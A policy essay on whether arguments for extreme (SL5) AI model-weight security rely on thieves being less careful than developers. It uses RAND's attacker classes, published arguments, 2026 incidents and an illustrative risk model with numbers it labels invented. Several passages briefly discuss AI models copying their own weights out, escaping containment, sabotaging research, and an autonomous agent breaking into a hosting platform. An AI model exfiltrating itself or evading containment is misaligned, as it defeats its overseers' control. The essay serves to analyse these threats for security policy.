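# The assumed safety gap in arguments for extreme model weight security

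## What extreme weight security is and whom it is meant to stop

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. Extreme weight security is protection strong enough to keep that file from the spy services of the most capable states, even when those services make stealing it a top priority. Many people who work on AI policy argue that the most capable models need this level of protection, if necessary inside projects that a government guards or runs.

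Part of the case for extreme weight security rests on the assumption that whoever steals a model will handle it less safely than the organisation that trained it. This is easy to believe of a criminal gang but less obvious for the intelligence service of a major power, which is the kind of thief extreme security is meant to stop. How much the assumption matters therefore depends on what a thief gains by copying a model and which thieves each level of protection keeps out.

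### What a thief gets by copying the weights

Training a frontier model is expensive, but running one is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research institute RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Training costs have since grown, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering. The trained model is stored in one file, and a thief who copies that file avoids the cost of training.

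The thief still needs computing power to run the model, staff who understand machine learning, and the architecture, meaning the structure of the network into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights (an engineer can memorize it) and thinks a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that these requirements are "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

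That judgement fits a thief who wants to run the model for a limited purpose, such as planning an attack. More ambitious thieves would run into obstacles, some of which Banerjee describes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post. A state such as Russia could not sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. It would also learn little from the weights about how to build the next model, since they reveal the architecture but few of the developer's research methods. But if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, the thief could extract trade secrets by questioning it, and an intruder able to reach the weights has probably taken many of those secrets already.

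Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is one that the developer has not yet released and uses internally to speed up its own research. If such a model made AI research five times faster, a country that was behind could use a stolen copy to catch up quickly. Computing power would then become a real constraint, because running many copies of the model as researchers takes a great many chips. An ordinary released model is less valuable, particularly if open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are only a few months behind it.

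How fast stolen weights lose their value also depends on how they are used. In a contest between countries, a newer model soon overtakes the stolen one, though Nevo thought a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But a stolen model that is capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon remains just as useful for that purpose after better models appear elsewhere.

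### Five security levels and five classes of attacker

RAND's study also introduced the scale that most of the debate now uses. Its researchers sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. To set the requirements for each level, they interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to a military takeover of the building. They then estimated which classes of attacker could use each method and assigned the countermeasures against it to the lowest level at which it becomes a realistic threat. Each level also includes the measures of all lower levels.

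The resources in the table below come from Nevo's interview. For the top class, they broadly match the description in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from the leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it answers to | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
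| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Dozens of people and up to $1 million, or an employee who already has access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people or more, several years, up to $1 billion |

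Insiders are in the same row of the table as organised crime because defending against either costs about the same. To illustrate the insider problem, Nevo supposed that 50 employees can read the weights and that the company is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one would leak the file is almost two in three. SL3 therefore requires a company to give fewer people access and to let them work with the model only through software that makes copying difficult.

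The budgets are rough orders of magnitude, but an OC5 operation may cost a hundred times as much as an OC4 operation, and it may use techniques years ahead of anything in the public literature. Accordingly, SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and SL5 for eight. At SL5 a developer keeps the weights, except for copies in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody works near them unsupervised. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve this, and the group behind the draft standard hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

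RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attacks in question, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the system thwarts most of them. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. A few believed that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo thought the evidence clearly refuted the idea that standard industry practice is enough, but also thought the second group overstated its case, because states have failed in the past to get information they badly wanted.

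### What the fifth level adds

The table implies that arguments about thieves in general do not support SL5 in particular. The prospect of a terrorist group or ransomware gang stealing a frontier model is a good reason to reach SL3, and the prospect of an ordinary state programme stealing one is a reason to go on to SL4. A developer already at SL4 would mainly gain protection from SL5 against the few states that can mount an OC5 operation. According to Nevo, most countries can manage nothing above OC4.

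RAND does not name the most capable states. Its evidence on the scale of state hacking largely concerns the United States, which carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and China, which a former FBI director implied employs more than 175,000 hackers. Nevo mentioned Russia and China as countries with many groups at the OC4 level. For an American developer, then, the thief that SL5 would stop and SL4 would not is most likely China, followed by Russia.

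The classes describe operations, however, and the same state can run operations in more than one class. The leading cyber powers can run over a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. SL4 should defeat most of their routine attempts, so SL5 matters only when one of these governments makes a particular model one of its few highest priorities. Thiergart and colleagues expect that to happen when an AI company comes close to automating AI research, which is also when Banerjee thinks a model would be most valuable to a thief.

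At least one developer similarly ties its security plans to the capabilities of its models. Its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends about SL2 for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. The developer concedes that well-resourced states might be interested in a model that could help with cyberattacks, but argues that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the damage and that higher security would slow innovation too much. It recommends SL4 only for models that automate machine-learning research, on the understanding that the whole field adopts it.

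This way of counting assumes that a developer moves up the security levels one at a time. Many are still at the lower levels. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some companies commit to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. A company that went straight from SL2 to SL5 would shut out gangs, insiders and dozens of state services, but SL3 and SL4 would have achieved most of that, so SL5 should not get credit for all of it.

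Stolen weights can also spread beyond the original thief. Banerjee suggests that a state might sell a stolen model to other governments for $100 million or more, although it would be unlikely to publish the file, since being exposed as the thief would harm its diplomatic relations. A buyer may be less careful than the thief. Others could also steal the thief's copy, which may be less well protected than the developer's. Stopping an OC5 operation therefore sometimes also keeps the weights from less capable actors.

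Thiergart and colleagues want their SL5 standard to deal not only with foreign states but also with AI models that copy their own weights out of the company, which they treat as a form of insider threat. Most of the defences overlap with those against spies, and the first draft contains no measures specific to self-copying models. An escaped model has no organisation behind it whose precautions could be compared with the developer's, so this part of the case for SL5 does not depend on any assumption that thieves are careless.

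### The safety gap

An organisation's safety practice is what it does to keep its AI from causing accidents, escaping human direction or being misused. The safety gap is how much more likely the thief's use of a model is to end in catastrophe than the developer's. As an invented example, if the developer's use carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and the thief's carried 15%, the gap would be ten percentage points. The gap would be zero if the two risks were equal, and negative if the thief were more careful and its risk were lower. A developer that cuts corners on safety raises its own risk, which narrows the gap even if the thief's risk stays the same.

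A thief can be hostile without being careless. An intelligence service could test a stolen model thoroughly, monitor it closely, keep it under firm control and then use it to disable another country's power grid. That would be a serious reason to prevent the theft, but it has nothing to do with poor safety practice and needs a separate argument.

Bengio and colleagues state the usual assumption that malicious actors who stole a closed model could remove its safeguards and would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push AI companies to deploy their models safely. They apply this to every kind of thief, from amateur hackers to nation-states, but the pressures they name are those on a company that sells a product to the public. A government is exempt from most of these pressures and subject to others, such as the fear of losing control of a system on its own territory.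 Each security level keeps out a different set of thieves, so the safety gap must be considered separately for each level. For SL5, the relevant gap is between the developer and the few most capable states, and we can infer little about it from a large gap between the developer and criminals, even a well-established one.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two cases that come closest are leaks. In 2023 someone posted Meta's Llama model online, when Meta was already giving it to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral uploaded a Mistral model known as Miqu. Mistral had distributed the model fairly freely, and its chief executive responded to the leak with a joke about attribution. Nevo did not consider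 either leak the kind of event the RAND study was about.

The incidents that became public in 2026 do not appear to include a confirmed theft either, although several came close to the subject:

- In July the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached internal datasets and credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models.
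- In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It copies some of the stronger model's abilities, and RAND counts it among its 38 methods of attack, but the weights themselves stay where they are.
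- In October criminals broke into the AI hosting company Fireworks twice. They took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The company's account does not mention weights.
- US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The alleged target was confidential talk about OpenAI's technology.

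The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, especially by the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Even the SolarWinds intrusion of 2019 and 2020 went unnoticed for about 14 months. In that case, hackers whom experts link to Russian intelligence planted a backdoor in the systems of 18,000 organisations. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it only in private. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a secret passphrase into a model and later use it to recognise a stolen copy offered to the public.

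Nobody outside the secret services has seen a state handle a stolen frontier model, so every claim about how carefully a state would do so, including the assumed safety gap, is an inference from other evidence.

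## Which published arguments assume a careless thief

We can test whether an argument depends on the safety gap by imagining a careful thief, such as an intelligence service that copies a model and then tests, monitors and controls it exactly as well as the developer does. If the argument still gives a strong reason to prevent the theft, it does not need the gap, even if its author believes thieves are reckless. If the reason disappears, the argument depends on the gap. Many arguments do so only partly, because a careful thief would still do some of the damage a careless one would.

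Applying this test takes some attention to wording, because published arguments often conflate two claims, sometimes in a single sentence. The first is that a thief could remove a model's safeguards. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that the thief would then take no precautions of its own when running the model.

### Misuse by a hostile thief

RAND's 2024 study, on which most of the later arguments build, starts with what a thief saves by stealing weights. The thief can then abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". The study adds that future models may become important to national security, which would give the public an interest in protecting them, alongside the company's interest in its intellectual property. It then discusses how to keep attackers out.

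RAND does not compare the thief's safety practice with the developer's at any of these steps. The missing restrictions are probably those a company places on its customers, for instance by training a model to refuse to help with a weapon. A foreign state that stole the model would be free of them even if its own internal controls were excellent. RAND also defines its five classes of attacker without regard to intentions or caution, so SL5 is aimed at the best-equipped attackers whatever they plan to do with the model.

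The study also leaves open which models need SL5. RAND limits that level to weights that someone deems critical to secure, gives danger to public safety as one reason to deem them critical, and calls the assessment of such dangers a nascent field. Anyone who cites RAND to support SL5 for a particular model therefore has to add an argument about what the most capable states would do with that model.

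Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes several such arguments in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). One, about misuse, is that a terrorist group or rogue state that stole a superintelligent model could get around its safety layers, and that any new weapons of mass destruction the model invented would soon spread to dozens of governments. This danger comes from what the thief wants, so better safety practice by the thief would not remove it. But terrorists and most rogue states cannot mount an OC5 operation, so the argument mainly supports SL3 and SL4, unless such groups got the weights from a more capable thief.

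A recent warning gives a better example of misuse by a top-tier state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency announced on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A state that obtained the discoveries could decrypt that data, and presumably so could one that stole a model able to repeat them. A disciplined intelligence service would probably do this more effectively than a careless one.

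### Removable safeguards

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the draft SL5 standard, gave a longer list of reasons in a 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She lists the loss of expensive intellectual property first, but she considers two other consequences of theft worse. The thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what purpose.

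*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) makes much the same point when it contrasts theft with harm from a model that stays inside the company. Once the weights are stolen, it argues, the developer has lost all control over them, and foreign governments or criminals can train the safety measures away. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them against unauthorised access, release and theft. The accompanying Code of Practice extends this duty until the provider publishes the model or securely deletes it. *Regulating AI Agents* traces this rule to the same concern, that losing control of a model may weaken safeguards against misuse.

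Removing a safeguard does not in itself show that a thief is careless. That depends on whether the thief puts other controls in its place. Safety training is partly meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model. An intelligence service might remove a model's refusals so that its own staff could write attack code, but still keep the model on an isolated network and record everything it did. Developers themselves run models with fewer restrictions internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that a developer's internal tools are less restricted than its products and recommends strong controls on what employees can do with them.

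Hostile use remains a danger even with such controls, and Thiergart's point about who uses the model still stands. A careful thief would, however, reduce the chance of an accident, or of a model escaping human direction after someone has removed its safety training. The argument from removable safeguards is therefore weaker without a safety gap, but it still has some force.

### Carelessness as the main premise

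Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team, gives the clearest reason to expect a gap. Ladish's February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argues that most developers' plans for keeping advanced AI safe require whoever runs the model to be quite cautious. OpenAI, for example, then planned to have human-level AI systems do safety research, but the same systems could just as easily help build more powerful AI. A rival under enough pressure to steal such a model would be unlikely to carry out the original developer's safety plan and might simply race ahead. Ladish adds that there is "quite a bit of a selection effect" among actors willing to steal models, and concludes that theft would probably raise existential risk significantly once AI reaches human level.

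Ladish presents the selection effect as a plausible guess and offers no evidence for it. The effect's strength depends on how much more likely careless actors are to steal than careful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all potential thieves are careless, and that 60% of the careless ones and 20% of the careful ones would steal a model. Three-quarters of the actual thieves would then be careless. Now suppose the potential thieves are major intelligence services, half of them still careless, and that 95% of the careless ones and 90% of the careful ones would steal if they could. Only about 51% of the actual thieves would then be careless.

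The second case seems closer to the truth for the states that SL5 is meant to stop. Ladish's examples include China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter and of 22 million US government personnel records. These suggest that major powers routinely steal secrets, so we can infer little from a theft about how a state would handle what it took. A selection effect could still appear if stealing a model near the point of automating AI research carried a serious risk of war, since only the more reckless governments might then attempt it. Ladish's separate argument from catastrophic misuse does not depend on the selection effect.

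Bengio and colleagues base a similar premise on incentives, since thieves would escape the outside pressures on legitimate companies. They compare a stolen model to an open-weight one that may lack the usual precautions around a release. They cite research for several claims in the passage, including the weakness of data-centre security, but none for the claim about incentives. That claim is about the pressures on a thief, whose actual behaviour could be better or worse than those pressures imply. Their report also makes no policy recommendations, so it is not a call for SL5.

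The comparison also depends on the developer. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that developers apply different safeguards and vary widely in how they try to reduce risk. Commercial pressure can make a company less careful. Anthropic warns in its policy that if cautious developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a letter defending open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) adds that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Microsoft is arguing for openness, not against security, but its point is relevant here because an outsider who cannot check how safely a developer runs its model cannot be sure that a thief would do worse.

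Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that hardly any other safety work matters if the leading developer cannot keep critical models away from people who would deploy them carelessly. Much current safety work assumes a cooperative operator who keeps the monitoring switched on, limits what the model can access, and preserves its training to refuse harmful requests. A careless thief would do none of this. The only remaining protections would be those built into the model that the thief did not want to reverse, such as good aims or perhaps the absence of certain dangerous knowledge. Building a model that is safe no matter who runs it is much harder than building one that is safe when its developer runs it.

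This argument depends entirely on the thief being careless, because a careful thief would keep the monitoring and other controls running. But even if every thief is careless, the conclusion does not follow. If several unsolved problems could each cause a catastrophe on their own, all of them matter. Even if every theft were prevented, the world would still be in serious trouble if people never learned to keep AI systems under human direction.

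Other researchers dispute the premises:

- Careful developers might hold most of the world's computing power and so stay ahead of careless users and any AI systems that escape them. This would work only if safety measures cost little and attack is not much easier than defence.
- The companies most likely to build such models may themselves do little except scale up as fast as they can. Theft would then add one more careless holder without introducing carelessness for the first time. It would still be bad, since each extra holder is another chance for something to go wrong.
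- The greatest danger may come from whoever first trains a dangerous model, since a thief only gets it later. The reply is that a thief could copy the weights as soon as training finishes.
- Leaks might cut AI companies' profits and slow the whole industry down, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from wider access.

Of these objections, the one about the companies' own behaviour most weakens the case for a safety gap, because critics can accept that thieves are careless and still deny that they are much worse than the developer.

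### Races and lost leads

In Aschenbrenner's account, the most frightening theft is that of a model able to do AI research on its own, at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. He describes roughly the following sequence:

1. China copies the weights and uses them to automate its own research, even if it was previously far behind.
2. The American lead disappears.
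3. A lead of even a few months in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage, so the Chinese government may well hurry, "skipping all the safety precautions" that a responsible American project would hope to take.
4. The United States has to hurry too, in order to avoid Chinese dominance.
5. Even if the United States wins narrowly, it has run enormous risks, because it had no time to make its own systems safe.

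Only step 3 concerns the thief's safety practice, and Aschenbrenner offers no evidence for it. The chapter lists more than a dozen real kinds of intrusion by states and other hackers, from phone hacking to the infiltration of a nuclear weapons programme, but these only support the claim that states can steal a model and don't show how they would run one. The motive he gives for haste, military advantage, applies to both countries, as he concedes in step 4. Elsewhere he suggests that caution might slow China less than the United States, and that some of the American caution would be unreasonable, but his worry there is that China might win rather than that it might cause an accident.

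If the Chinese project is as careful as the American one, steps 1 and 2 still hold, but step 4 is weaker because a Chinese project that stopped to test its models would put less pressure on its rival to rush. The argument is less powerful without the gap but still works, because much of the harm in Aschenbrenner's sequence comes from the developer, which becomes less careful once it has lost its lead. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time for safety, while one or two months would leave none. The argument therefore also assumes that the developer would spend a longer lead on safety rather than on moving further ahead.

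Lohn's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission gives some reason to doubt that China would behave as step 3 predicts. He describes American companies as racing, regardless of cost, towards a system that can improve itself, and says China appears to be running a different race. If he is right, the United States, which already holds the weights, may be more likely than China to rush through an intelligence explosion. But stealing a research model could change China's priorities.

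Lohn's own worry about theft is that China could use stolen weights, training methods or chips to help its domestic industry and to undercut American markets and influence. This worry does not involve safety, and a careful Chinese company would do these things at least as well as a careless one.

Much of the policy writing makes the same kind of case. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cite estimates that Chinese AI is only 7 to 10 months behind and want the United States to protect its unreleased models to keep that lead. Thiergart and colleagues justify their draft SL5 standard by arguing that rival states would have strong incentives to acquire a model that could automate AI research, or to prevent others from having it. They make no claim about how carefully those states would run such a model.

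None of these arguments depends on a safety gap, but each assumes that the developer's country should stay ahead. Aschenbrenner says so openly when he writes of preserving the free world against authoritarian states. Someone who rejects that view, or who lives in a third country and trusts neither side, will find these arguments less persuasive. They may ask which country would handle the technology more safely, which makes the safety gap important again.

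### Sabotage and escape

Thiergart considers what case for SL5 would remain if China had caught up and was publishing most of its models openly. China would then gain little by stealing American weights, but she argues that SL5 would still matter as a defense against sabotage. When AI systems begin to do most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a setback of weeks, or even days, might put one side permanently behind. Each country would have a strong incentive to damage the other's models or training data, perhaps so subtly that the victim noticed only disappointing results.

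A saboteur does not need to run the model, so the saboteur's safety practices are irrelevant to this argument. Protection against sabotage also differs somewhat from protection against theft. The draft standard sets different building requirements for developers who fear only the theft of weights and keys and for those who also fear sabotage. This argument therefore supports SL5 as a general security standard better than it supports spending extra money to keep the weights secret.

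Thiergart's talk also covers models that escape on their own, a threat that involves no thief. She does not believe any system could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could give people time to find better solutions. Aschenbrenner likewise calls security the first line of defence against uncontrolled AI.

### What companies and officials have said in 2026

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 comes closest to making the safety gap an explicit condition. It sets out what all frontier developers should do once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Each developer should then be able to argue convincingly that stealing its weights would not make anyone, including groups backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks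 this would probably require about SL4. It also says developers should aim their security at the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, while developers inside the regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights.

The requirement lapses only when others can verify that a potential thief is safe, so the condition is not quite the same as a safety gap. Developers would still have to guard against a government that ran its models safely but let nobody check, because it would be outside the regime. The regime would also have to enforce Anthropic's recommendations, which cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so membership would give some assurance about a state's intentions.

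Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, explains that the company moved some measures, including a RAND security level, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic reasoned that keeping them as commitments might make it fall behind less careful competitors, which would be bad for safety. This reasoning also assumes a safety gap, but the gap is between Anthropic and competitors that have not stolen its weights.

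How much a thief's identity matters can depend on the model. In an earlier revision, in May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard of the time to withstand employees working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the danger from models able to help with biological or chemical weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards) than through theft. For models that could automate AI research, it expected the main danger to come from sabotage by the models themselves. In both cases, the company concluded that who stole the model made little difference to the overall risk.

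Outside the companies, people who call for better security mostly appeal to national security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the federal government to take responsibility for the security of frontier developers instead of leaving it to private business decisions. *AI Security Priorities* collected the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important measure they considered. The paper justifies government involvement on the grounds that the threat is too large for any single company to handle. It discloses that several of its authors work for a firm that sells AI security services.

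Faisal's article, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, shows how far current practice is from any of these goals. Two people familiar with the matter put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic places state attackers who chain previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current protections. The reviews warn of "catastrophic misuse" if a state stole the most advanced models, again a claim about what the thief would want to do.

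### How the arguments sort

The table sorts the arguments by what happens to them if the thief is as careful as the developer. Those in the first group need a large gap in safety practice between the two, because a slight one would hardly justify the cost of SL5. Authors who make several arguments appear more than once.

| Role of the safety gap | Argument | Made by | What is left with a careful thief |
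|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a large gap | Actors willing to steal a model are unusually reckless | Ladish | Nothing, though the separate argument from misuse stands |
| Needs a large gap | Thieves escape the pressures that make companies careful | Bengio and colleagues | Deliberate misuse only |
| Needs a large gap | Leaks to careless users make other safety work nearly pointless | Some AI safety researchers | Nothing, and the inference fails even with a careless thief |
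| Weaker without a gap | Theft starts a race that leaves no time for safety | Aschenbrenner | The lost lead and a milder race |
| Weaker without a gap | A thief can remove the safeguards | Thiergart; *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*; *Regulating AI Agents* | Hostile use, but fewer accidents |
| Weaker without a gap | Developers should guard against states outside a safety regime | Anthropic | The full requirement, until the state joins a regime that others can check |
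| Does not use the gap | A hostile thief could misuse the model | RAND; Aschenbrenner; Ladish | Everything |
| Does not use the gap | Theft costs a company or country its investment or lead | RAND; Lohn; Covino and Delaney; Thiergart and colleagues | Everything |
| Does not use the gap | Rivals could sabotage a model, or a model could escape | Thiergart; Aschenbrenner (escape only) | Everything |

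Policy writers use the arguments in the last group most, but not all of them justify SL5. The argument from misuse justifies it only if one of the few most capable states would use the model for something terrible. The argument from losing a lead justifies it only if stolen weights would save such a state a significant amount of time.

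## A simple model of what theft costs

An argument for extreme security that gets weaker without a safety gap may still be strong enough to justify that security. That depends on how dangerous each holder of the weights would be, how many thefts the security prevents and what risks it creates. The short calculation below combines these factors. It is only an illustration, does not come from the published debate, and uses only invented numbers.

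### The inputs

The calculation concerns one AI model and one possible thief. It counts only catastrophes that the organisation running the model did not intend, such as accidents, misuse by outsiders, or an AI escaping human control. It leaves out deliberate attacks by the thief.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that the developer causes a catastrophe if nobody steals the weights | 0.10 |
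| d′ | The same chance after a theft, when a rival is putting the developer under pressure | 0.12 |
| t | Chance that the thief causes a catastrophe with the stolen weights | 0.30, 0.12 or 0.05 |
| g | The safety gap, t − d′ | 0.18, 0 or −0.07 |
| s | Chance that the thief ends up ahead of the developer after a theft | 0.4 |
| q | Cut in the probability of theft that extreme security buys | 0.5 |
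| C | Risk of catastrophe that the security itself adds | 0.03 |

For example, q would be 0.5 if extreme security lowered the chance of theft from 70% to 20%. C covers side effects such as slowing a careful developer or keeping outside researchers from checking its work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival, so risks of 10% or more may be less extreme than they look.

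Let L be the loss from theft, meaning the amount by which a theft raises the overall chance of catastrophe. Extreme security prevents that loss with probability q and adds a risk of C, so its net benefit is

qL − C

A net benefit of 0.05 means the security makes a catastrophe five percentage points less likely. The thief's safety practice affects the result only through L, and there are at least three reasonable ways to work out L.

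### Added risk

Suppose that everyone who runs the model has a separate chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one catastrophe is enough to ruin things for everybody. After a theft, the world is safe only if the developer avoids a catastrophe, which has probability 1 − d′, and the thief does too, which has probability 1 − t. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − (1 − d′)(1 − t), or d′ + t(1 − d′). Without the theft it would have been d. The difference is the loss:

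L = (d′ − d) + t(1 − d′)

The first term is the extra risk from a developer under pressure. The second is the thief's own risk, counted only in cases where the developer has not already caused a catastrophe.

With a reckless thief (t = 0.30), L is 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.88, or 0.284. Half of that is 0.142, and subtracting C leaves a net benefit of about 0.112. With a thief as careful as the developer (t = 0.12), L falls to about 0.126 and the net benefit to 0.033. With a thief much more careful than the developer (t = 0.05), the net benefit is only 0.002.

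Closing the safety gap therefore removes about 70% of the net benefit but does not reverse it, because even a thief with the developer's own safety standards adds a second chance for something to go wrong.

### Replaced risk

Now suppose that only the holder who ends up ahead determines the outcome. This might be true if the most advanced AI let its owner overtake or shut down every other project, so that whoever fell behind never had the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. The developer stays ahead if there is no theft. After a theft, the thief ends up ahead with probability s, and the chance of catastrophe becomes (1 − s)d′ + st. Subtracting d gives

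L = (d′ − d) + s(t − d′)

The second bracket is the safety gap. If the thief is as careful as the developer, that term is zero, because a theft can only replace one holder with another who is equally dangerous. Only the extra risk from pressure on the developer remains.

With the reckless thief, L is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.18, or 0.092, and the net benefit is 0.016. With equal care, L is 0.02 and the net benefit is −0.020, so extreme security does more harm than good. With the more careful thief, L is −0.008 and the net benefit is −0.034. Theft then makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, because there is a 40% chance that a safer organisation takes the lead. Even security with no other drawbacks would be a mistake in this case, and more effective security would do more harm. With these inputs, L is negative whenever t is below 0.07.

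The formula favors extreme security in one respect, because it assumes that the thief had no chance of ending up ahead without the theft. If a rival state already had some chance, only the increase from the theft would count, so s would be smaller.

### A thief who would catch up anyway

Both versions so far assume that the thief would otherwise never have an equally capable model. That suits a criminal gang, but at least one of the states that SL5 is meant to stop has a strong AI industry of its own. The Soviet atomic bomb is a precedent. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a historical study published on a web forum, the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of an American design that two spies had supplied. The historian David Holloway, whom the study quotes, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which would mean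 the theft only brought the bomb forward by a few years.

To represent this, suppose that a thief who fails to steal the weights later builds an equal model and runs it with a risk of t0. If each holder's risk again counts separately, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is (1 − d)(1 − t0) without the theft and (1 − d′)(1 − t) with it. The loss is the difference:

L = (1 − d)(1 − t0) − (1 − d′)(1 − t)

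If the thief would be just as dangerous later as now, so that t0 = t, this shrinks to (1 − t)(d′ − d). With the example's numbers, that is less than 0.02 for any thief, so the net benefit of extreme security is negative in all three cases, including that of the reckless thief, whose recklessness the world faces with or without the theft.

| Thief's risk | Safety gap | Net benefit with added risk | Net benefit with replaced risk | Net benefit if the thief catches up later (t0 = t) |
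|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.112 | 0.016 | −0.02 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.033 | −0.020 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.002 | −0.034 | −0.02 |

When t0 is zero, this formula reduces to the one for added risk. The ordinary added-risk argument therefore assumes that a would-be thief who fails to steal the weights will either never get such a model or will run it perfectly safely.

If a thief would catch up even without stealing the weights, the case for extreme security depends mainly on whether delay would make that thief safer, and hardly on how the thief compares with the developer. Extreme security would be worthwhile only if delay lowered the thief's risk by at least about five percentage points, for example from 0.30 to 0.25, from 0.12 to 0.07, or from 0.05 to almost zero.

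Delay might help, since safety research would continue in the meantime, but it could also make the thief more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a game-theory paper about races between states, finds that the effect depends on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is. A fairly capable laggard facing a very hostile rival will use technology it poorly understands, because that is its best hope of winning. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the shared risk falls. In the formula, t0 is then higher than t, and the theft may reduce the danger. If the two sides are less hostile or the laggard is weaker, it does not use the technology at all unless it catches up. That makes t0 roughly zero, as in the ordinary added-risk case. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI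 Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support for the idea that laggards take desperate risks, at least among people playing a simplified race.

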